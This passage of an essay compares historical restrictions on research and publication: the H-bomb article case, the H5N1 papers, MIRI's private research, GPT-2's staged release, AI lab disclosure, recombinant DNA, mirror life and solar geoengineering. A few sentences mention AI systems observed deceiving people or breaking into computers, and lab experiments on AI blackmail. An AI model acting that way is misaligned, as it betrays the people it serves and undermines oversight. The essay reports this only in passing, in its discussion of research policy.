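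Warren also held that the public did not need the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland disagreed in his article, arguing that when a few experts can declare subjects off-limits, they protect the people who make nuclear weapons from criticism. He wanted to show that an ordinary reporter could find out the supposed secret, and that is hard to show without printing the findings. But having an independent expert read the article and confirm that the secret was already public would have made much the same point without spreading the details.

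The case collapsed because the information was already available. According to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, an essay giving the magazine's side, the government admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as revealing as Morland's article and put them on public library shelves. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a list of published sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a nuclear hobbyist, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published it, and several others threatened to. In September the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

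The government had delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. The Harvard Crimson's *Government gives up efforts to suppress* reports that the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, put its legal costs at $150,000 and called the financial effect "catastrophic". Macmillan's textbook notes that none of the articles published at the time gave precise instructions for designing a weapon. A letter to the editor reproduced in Western Washington University's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?* says there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of *The Progressive*. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a government with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to reveal what it had read. But it would also need scarce materials and a large industry, which a magazine article could not provide.

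The secrecy also made it hard to debate whether it was justified, because an authority that can withhold technical information can often withhold the evidence that doing so is pointless. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied in an opinion that the government classified, and the magazine's editors were not allowed to read it. The government also classified the physicists' letter, which was evidence that the information was public.

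### Two papers on bird flu, 2011–2012

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers describing altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers.

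On 21 November the board recommended that journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. This was its first such recommendation since it began work in 2005, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board wanted people to know about the danger. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members explained that until these experiments nobody had known whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, and that governments could now prepare in case such a virus evolved naturally. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals held the papers back. In January 2012 the researchers and others in the field also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days.

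Laboratories watching for outbreaks in many countries could have used the details, but the plan failed because no system existed for choosing recipients, sending them the information securely and keeping it confidential. The methods were also familiar enough that a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what was missing. In February, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers.

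The board met again in late March to consider revised papers and hear a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data and methods after some scientific clarifications. All 18 voters had seen Fouchier's full paper and heard the same evidence, but they disagreed about the risk. The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near future, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse. They also doubted it would help much with surveillance, because health officials could not yet detect a dangerous new strain before it spread.

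The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*, and both papers were published by the end of June. The restriction had lasted about half a year. There is no public sign that anyone has used either paper to cause harm, but that doesn't show the minority was wrong, since a small chance of a pandemic can persist for years without one happening. The pause on experiments lasted until January 2013, much longer than the researchers had planned.

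The board concluded that officials should identify dangerous research early, because they have few good options once a manuscript is ready. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the government had just introduced a policy of routinely reviewing research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The rules have since become stricter about experiments but not much stricter about publication. In July, the United States Government (2026) issued the current policy, which bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might fall into this category before they can receive funding. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy only suggests that journals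 consider reviewing risky papers more strictly. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), a summary by the federal health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede publishing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explained that federal rules mostly leave out privately funded research, and the new policy acknowledges that only legislation can stop all dangerous work. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless foreign institutions or countries of concern are involved. Work that the government had already suspended will stay suspended until agencies issue detailed guidance. The policy gives them 180 days, although NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk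 Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the deadline as 120.

Stopping an experiment avoids having to decide who may read the results, but it also means that nobody learns them, including any that would have helped to prevent a natural pandemic. Scientists can still argue in public about whether the ban is worth that loss.

### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot could defeat Szilard's plan alone because one publication was enough to reveal a result. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each publish the same information, and each decides independently whether that would do more good than harm. Since only one of them has to publish, the most optimistic person determines the outcome, and that person is likely to have underestimated the harm.

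Suppose that 20 people hold a dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. Each has a 95% chance of getting it right, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one releases it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The chance would be about 23% with five people and over 99% with 100, even if none of them were malicious or especially careless.

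Bostrom and his colleagues suggest several remedies. The people involved can share their reasons before acting. Someone who finds that nobody else wants to publish can treat this as evidence that they are mistaken. The group can also defer to a vote or an institution. If the 20 people decided by majority, at least 11 would have to be wrong at once for the group to err, and the chance of that would be about one in two billion.

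That figure is far too reassuring, because it holds only if people make their mistakes independently. In early 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all thought a bomb was unlikely for many years. Weart explains that nobody had seriously considered producing the materials that would make one practical. Twenty physicists who shared that assumption would have made the same mistake, so a vote would have done little to correct it. Joliot doesn't fit the model perfectly, because he was also worried about credit and funding.

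By the same arithmetic, a group that requires unanimity to publish can stay silent by mistake. Suppose that publishing would be beneficial but all 20 people have to agree, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. There is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote stops one person from blocking publication, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the group shares. If a profession wrongly believes that a subject is dangerous, the few members who see the mistake will be outvoted, and they will keep quiet if they follow a norm of deferring to colleagues.

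There is some reason to be more cautious about publishing recipes, because nobody can take back a published recipe, whereas a group can end its silence later. But it will do so only if its members keep discussing whether the silence is justified. Breit's committee could reconsider a paper because its members had read it, an opportunity LessWrong's users did not have during the ban on Roko's basilisk.

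### MIRI's private research, 2018–2020

Yudkowsky's research organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted a broad policy of technical secrecy in 2018. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. He called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

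MIRI was trying to understand how to build advanced AI that people could safely direct. Soares feared that some of its insights might also help others build more powerful AI, and that it could take years to find out which ones. He thought MIRI should share its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and so makes calculations more reliable but not faster. But they might be more like probability theory, which eventually helped people invent machine learning, though nobody could have predicted this from the theory alone. In that case, publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

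Soares also argued that secrecy let researchers think more freely. Some had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to publish. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy here reduced a chilling effect, whereas it usually causes one. Soares gave practical reasons too: MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time.

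Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment would at least show other researchers what such a policy did, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). It has shown them little. In December 2020 Soares reported that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as quoted in *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*. Secrecy may have deprived MIRI of criticism that would have exposed the problems sooner, or the research may have been too difficult for anyone. Outsiders have not seen most of the research, so they can't tell which explanation is right or whether any of the work was dangerous.

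MIRI's staff kept their technical ideas private but continued to argue in public that AI could kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote a bestselling book about that risk. In 2010, Yudkowsky had done nearly the opposite when he banned a whole topic to contain one idea.

### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

Three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI withheld a finished language model, GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage in a plausible style. It published a paper and released a small version, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

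Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and academics complained that they could not check its results. OpenAI called its approach a staged release. It published larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. Between stages it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. Before the full release, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and released their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing power. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that people trying to detect machine-written text needed to study such models. Many other groups could have decided to release one for the same reasons, so OpenAI's restraint could only delay the release of such a model.

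OpenAI reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) that it had found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, but no direct evidence that anyone had misused it. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. GPT-2's text could deceive readers, however. That autumn Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received on the proposal. In a test he ran afterwards, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from human ones. Weiss told officials what he had done and asked them to remove the comments.

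The misuse OpenAI feared became common only with later models. In May 2024 the company said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its systems, run by groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled with AI-generated text. The nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 probably prevented little misuse, since there was no surge once the full model was available. The delay did give researchers time to test ways of detecting the model's output, and it did the public little harm, because anyone could read about what GPT-2 did and argue about whether OpenAI was right to withhold it.

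### What AI laboratories publish in 2026

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped releasing its best models for others to run themselves. From 2020 it offered access to GPT-3 through its own servers, which let it watch for abuse and cut off users. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it also declined to describe the model's size, training data or training methods, citing competition and safety. Because both are reasons for secrecy, outsiders cannot easily tell how much each one matters.

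Other companies have become more guarded too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere grade AI companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some developers do publish the weights of powerful models, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did so in January 2025 and described its training methods in a paper. Such releases limit what more secretive companies can achieve by withholding similar models.

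In 2026 the leading American laboratories generally keep the weights, data and detailed training methods of their best models private, but publish a good deal about how those models can go wrong, including OpenAI's experiments on text about misbehaving AIs and Anthropic's on blackmail. California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Since January it has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The editors of *The Progressive* got no such explanation from the classified opinion in their case.

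### When the warning gives something away

Joliot's paper of April 1939 gave no instructions for a bomb, but it persuaded scientists that a chain reaction might work, which was enough for some of them to alert their governments. This counts against the view that only instructions are dangerous. In Bostrom's terms, the paper was closer to an idea hazard than a data hazard. Critics who fear that talk of superintelligence will start a race can reasonably cite it.

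But the paper contained a new measurement that few laboratories could have made. People who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone usually add no such evidence that it can be built. If these warnings stopped, officials would still hear AI companies promoting their technology but would hear less about why it might be dangerous.

Secrecy about the bomb eventually covered debate as well as technical detail. In July 1945 Szilard, who had worked hard to keep fission secret, organised a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had first refused public terms of surrender. Seventy scientists on the project signed. The petition contained no technical information useful to an enemy, but the army classified it, and Truman apparently never saw it. The public could not discuss whether to use the bomb because they did not know it existed until Hiroshima.

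## Recombinant DNA and solar geoengineering, where research and debate were restricted differently

The public heard about the possible dangers of genetic engineering before anyone knew whether they were real, whereas it had learned about the atomic bomb only after Hiroshima. In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments and published their reasons in the journal *Science*. Climate scientists did nearly the reverse with solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. No rule stopped them from studying it, but for decades many of them thought it better not to discuss it.

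### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put this recombinant DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the DNA it carries whenever it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

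In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the new DNA might spread widely. They acknowledged that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.

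Time's *Doomsday* likened this appeal to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. But the physicists wanted to continue their research and hide the results, while the biologists stopped some of their research and publicly explained why. Their explanation revealed little, because several laboratories were already planning such experiments.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. For riskier work, they would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained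 off-limits. The NIH issued similar rules in June 1976.

Other people soon joined the argument. When Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and suspended that research in the city. A panel of residents then questioned experts for months and recommended allowing it with extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977.

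NIH scientists also tested one of the feared outcomes. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, according to results published in 1979. One virus can't represent all viruses, but the finding helped persuade the NIH to relax its rules. In 1982, US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the moratorium had been a mistake.

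He may have been right that the danger was small. If so, the biologists delayed some useful research for no benefit. But they had said exactly what they feared, so other scientists could test those fears and officials could loosen the rules when the evidence came in.

### What the Asilomar meeting left out

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who thinks people remember Asilomar too fondly. He describes the meeting as "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides and little discussion of the people the technology would affect. He says the scientists began to work out guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability.

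From the start, the organisers had also excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. They had a practical reason, since the meeting lasted only four days and its participants knew much more about bacteria than about ethics or arms control. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that this choice turned a political question into a technical one that scientists could settle among themselves.

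The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. In 1972 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but around the time of the meeting it was setting up a large secret programme to develop them with genetic engineering. A session on weapons at Asilomar would hardly have uncovered the programme, but it might have drawn attention to the treaty's lack of inspections.

Leaving a subject off an agenda is a much weaker restriction than a taboo. Anyone could discuss weapons or human genetics outside Asilomar, and many people did. But because Asilomar shaped the official rules, its omissions carried over into them. The NIH guidelines dealt with accidents and included little about deliberate harm.

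### The 2024 warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that such bacteria would spread worldwide and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms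 unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but would allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs.

Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves. Ornes recounts that when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in 2019 to suggest projects for the National Science Foundation, everyone liked the idea of mirror bacteria, but nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risks. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted other experts privately, and a growing group spent the next two years trying to prove the fear wrong. They briefed officials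 in several governments before going public. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh describes a security committee that heard about the danger a few weeks early, on condition that its members kept quiet until publication.

The scientists considered whether to publish at all. The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* accepts that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. But without a warning, well-meaning researchers would probably have built mirror bacteria and accidentally made them more dangerous. For instance, to grow the bacteria in standard laboratory conditions, researchers might have engineered them to digest ordinary glucose, which would also have helped them survive in the wild.

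The report also argues that publishing gave malicious people little help. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. Few terrorists could manage that alone, but they might one day use what well-meaning scientists had developed. By discouraging that work, a warning could deprive them of far more help than it gave them. But according to Zadeh, George Church, one of the scientists behind the warning, said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start with what scientists had published. If he is right, silence in 2024 would have come too late to withhold the most useful information.

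Critics mostly objected to the proposed limits on research. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington compared them to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". He expected mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary ones. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, wrote in *Nature* that mirror bacteria are a long way off. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium contains hundreds to thousands of different components. Some sugars also occur naturally in both mirror-image forms, so the immune system might recognise a mirror bacterium better than it recognises isolated mirror proteins.

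Zhu proposed waiting until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts before deciding on restrictions. He thought there would still be time, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. Scientists would know more by then, but they would also have more equipment, careers and investment at stake. Zhu himself is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, because it could speed up drug discovery. Adamala would stop just short of building one, since she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward.

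Both sides can now argue this in public, and the warning has already changed what scientists do. In 2025, two of the scientists behind it wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have refused to support such work. Governments have been slower to act. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out a policy response, and urged them to explain the risk openly.

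### Why climate scientists avoided solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions show that reflecting sunlight can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed tiny reflective particles, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius the next year. In the 1970s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had suggested doing something similar on purpose.

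Many climate scientists nevertheless avoided solar geoengineering. The main argument for not discussing it at all was that politicians would use it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The side effects could also be serious, including changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. The reflective particles fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, so people would have to keep replacing them, and if they stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly. But scientists can study these risks without recommending the technology.

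Environmentalists had once opposed talk of adapting to climate change for much the same reason. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called adaptation a kind of laziness. He later said he had been wrong to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, because poor countries needed help with changes that were already happening.

Paul Crutzen made geoengineering much harder to avoid discussing. He had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, which made him hard to dismiss as a crank or a friend of the oil industry. In his 2006 essay in *Climatic Change*, "Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections", he noted that sulphur pollution near the ground kills hundreds of thousands of people a year but also reflects sunlight, so cleaning the air would save lives but speed up warming. Because particles last much longer in the stratosphere, he suggested that releasing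 a much smaller amount of sulphur there could replace the lost cooling, at a cost of perhaps $25–50 billion a year. He still thought cutting emissions would be far better, but called the hope that countries would cut them enough a "pious wish".

Some scientists had tried to prevent the essay's publication. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the same issue that their reasons were sincere but not wholly scientific. He supported publication and further research, and suggested that scientists agree not to deploy geoengineering in the meantime. Another commentary, by the atmospheric scientist Mark Lawrence, was titled "The Geoengineering Dilemma: To Speak or not to Speak".

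Research grew quickly afterwards, and in 2009 Britain's Royal Society published a major report on geoengineering. Emissions were still rising, so scientists might have taken up the subject anyway. But Crutzen's standing probably made it safer for less famous people to speak. Price hoped his own standing and Cambridge's would help the study of existential risk in the same way.

### Experiments on the moral hazard argument

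The fear that discussing geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions is called the moral hazard argument. The term comes from insurance, where people may take less care of things they have insured.

Some weakening of efforts to cut emissions would make sense if geoengineering worked. Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions costs $80 and avoids $100 of damage. If reflecting sunlight cut that damage to $60, preventing the emissions would no longer be worth the cost. The danger is that people will rely on the lower figure before anyone knows whether it is right, or that those who save the $80 will leave others to suffer the damage. Critics have a good example in Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who in 2008 opposed a bill to limit emissions while promoting geoengineering as a way to deal with warming for a few billion dollars a year.

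Christine Merk and two colleagues tested the moral hazard argument on members of the public in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016). They told some of their more than 650 German participants about putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, but not the others. Everyone could then buy real carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. The informed group bought more offsets than the uninformed group, the opposite of what the moral hazard argument implies. The data suggested that people saw the technology as a threat and wanted to make it less necessary.

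Later studies have not consistently found this increase. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), Merk and Gernot Wagner showed different messages to about 340,000 Facebook users and measured how they responded to an environmental group's appeal. For the most part, people were as willing to engage after messages that mentioned geoengineering as after other climate messages. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo tested 2,284 Americans, measuring donations of real money, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce emissions. They found no significant effect, and further tests ruled out an effect big enough to matter, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

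In a 2019 experiment, *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found some moral hazard. Americans who saw geoengineering described as a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions. Describing it as disastrous also reduced support for cutting emissions, while presenting it as a small part of the solution largely avoided these effects. This is a reason to describe the technology accurately, and critics can't expose exaggerated promises about it unless they can discuss it.

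Fear of moral hazard can also do harm when the hazard is absent. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, describes a game in which a group had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others chose how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The others kept contributing when geoengineering was used. But the players who made the decision expected them to contribute less and often refused to use it, which left everyone worse off. A game isn't enough to decide whether governments should use the real technology, but the result suggests that leaders may misjudge how the public will react.

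The moral hazard argument resembles the distraction hypothesis about AI, since both predict that attention to one thing will reduce concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did not stop people worrying about immediate harms, and most information about geoengineering has not stopped people supporting emission cuts. Both sets of experiments are limited because they tested the effect of brief messages on ordinary people, not the effect of years of lobbying on legislators.

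The moral hazard argument about geoengineering has a stronger theoretical basis than the hypothesis that warnings about extinction from AI distract from present harms. Geoengineering can partly substitute for cutting emissions, so a government that had it might reasonably cut emissions less. A warning about extinction is no substitute for fixing a biased hiring program, so it could distract from that work only by competing for limited attention, time and money. If moral hazard is hard to find even where people have a plausible reason to do less, critics of extinction warnings need good evidence before they assume a similar effect.

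### The proposed non-use agreement, and policy by 2026

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues published *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement*, with an open letter that hundreds of academics have since signed. They argued that nobody can fully know the risks in advance, that no existing institution could control the technology fairly, and that the prospect of using it would help industry delay emissions cuts. They asked governments to ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents on the technology, and neither fund its development nor deploy it. They also asked governments to oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science.

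The proposal would not ban climate research in general, and its supporters said it would not broadly limit academic freedom. A ban on deployment or outdoor tests would leave people free to argue about the technology. But keeping it out of official assessments would limit what governments learn about it, including its dangers.

More than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, replied in an open letter in February 2023. They supported research, including small field experiments, but said this did not mean they supported use. They expected governments to consider using the technology within one or two decades and wanted a thorough assessment before then. Opponents worry that research creates momentum towards deployment, as researchers and funders come to depend on it. That can happen, but research can also uncover a reason to stop.

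Opposition has already stopped some solar geoengineering research. Harvard scientists planned a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 to test equipment without releasing any particles. A later flight would have released at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust. After environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected, an advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. The objectors cared more about where such research would lead and who had agreed to it than about the dust.

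At the start of 2026, no treaty specifically governed solar geoengineering, and governments were taking different approaches to it. African environment ministers had backed a non-use agreement. In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers had recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment while allowing responsible research. Britain was funding a £57 million research programme that included plans for small outdoor experiments. Stardust, a private company, had raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles but kept their composition secret at the time.

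Several US states have gone further than the non-use campaign and made geoengineering illegal. Florida's 2025 law allows up to five years in prison. Some supporters of these bans believe that aircraft are already spraying the population with chemicals. This conspiracy theory dates from the 1990s, long before most people had heard of Crutzen's idea, and it spread despite scientists' silence about geoengineering.

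### Where AI differs

Grace lists recombinant DNA and geoengineering among the technologies that people have slowed down because of safety or ethical concerns. She suggests that AI companies could agree on Asilomar-style precautions. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where participants endorsed 23 principles but did not agree to pause anything.

A pause was easier to organise for recombinant DNA research in 1974 than it would be for AI now. Most of the DNA research took place in universities and public institutes, and the NIH could refuse to fund scientists who ignored its rules. Private companies build the most powerful AI systems with investors' money, so no single funder can stop them. Geoengineering differs from both because one country or rich company might eventually be able to cool the whole planet alone.

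AI also changes faster. The NIH issued its guidelines nearly two years after Berg's letter. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so precautions designed for one may not suit the next. By contrast, scientists who worry about mirror life probably have at least a decade to agree on rules.

Some of these dangers are easier to test than others. The NIH could feed altered bacteria to mice in a secure laboratory, and climate scientists can learn from volcanoes. Immunologists can study how the body responds to mirror molecules, but nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium to test whether it would escape human control. Similarly, AI researchers can observe existing systems deceiving people or breaking into computers, but this can't show for certain what a superintelligence would do. People who demand proof that a disaster would happen before they allow discussion of it are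 therefore asking for evidence that no safe experiment could provide.

The largest difference may be money. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says that nobody had yet put the biologists' techniques to practical use, although they expected important uses to follow. Few people would have lost large sums from a pause of several months. Solar geoengineering has attracted little investment, but fossil fuel companies could profit if it became an excuse to delay emissions cuts. AI companies already sell the technology they warn about, and their staff and investors hold shares whose value depends on its continued growth. A pause would cost them far more than it cost Berg and his colleagues, so they have more reason to prefer that the subject not come up.
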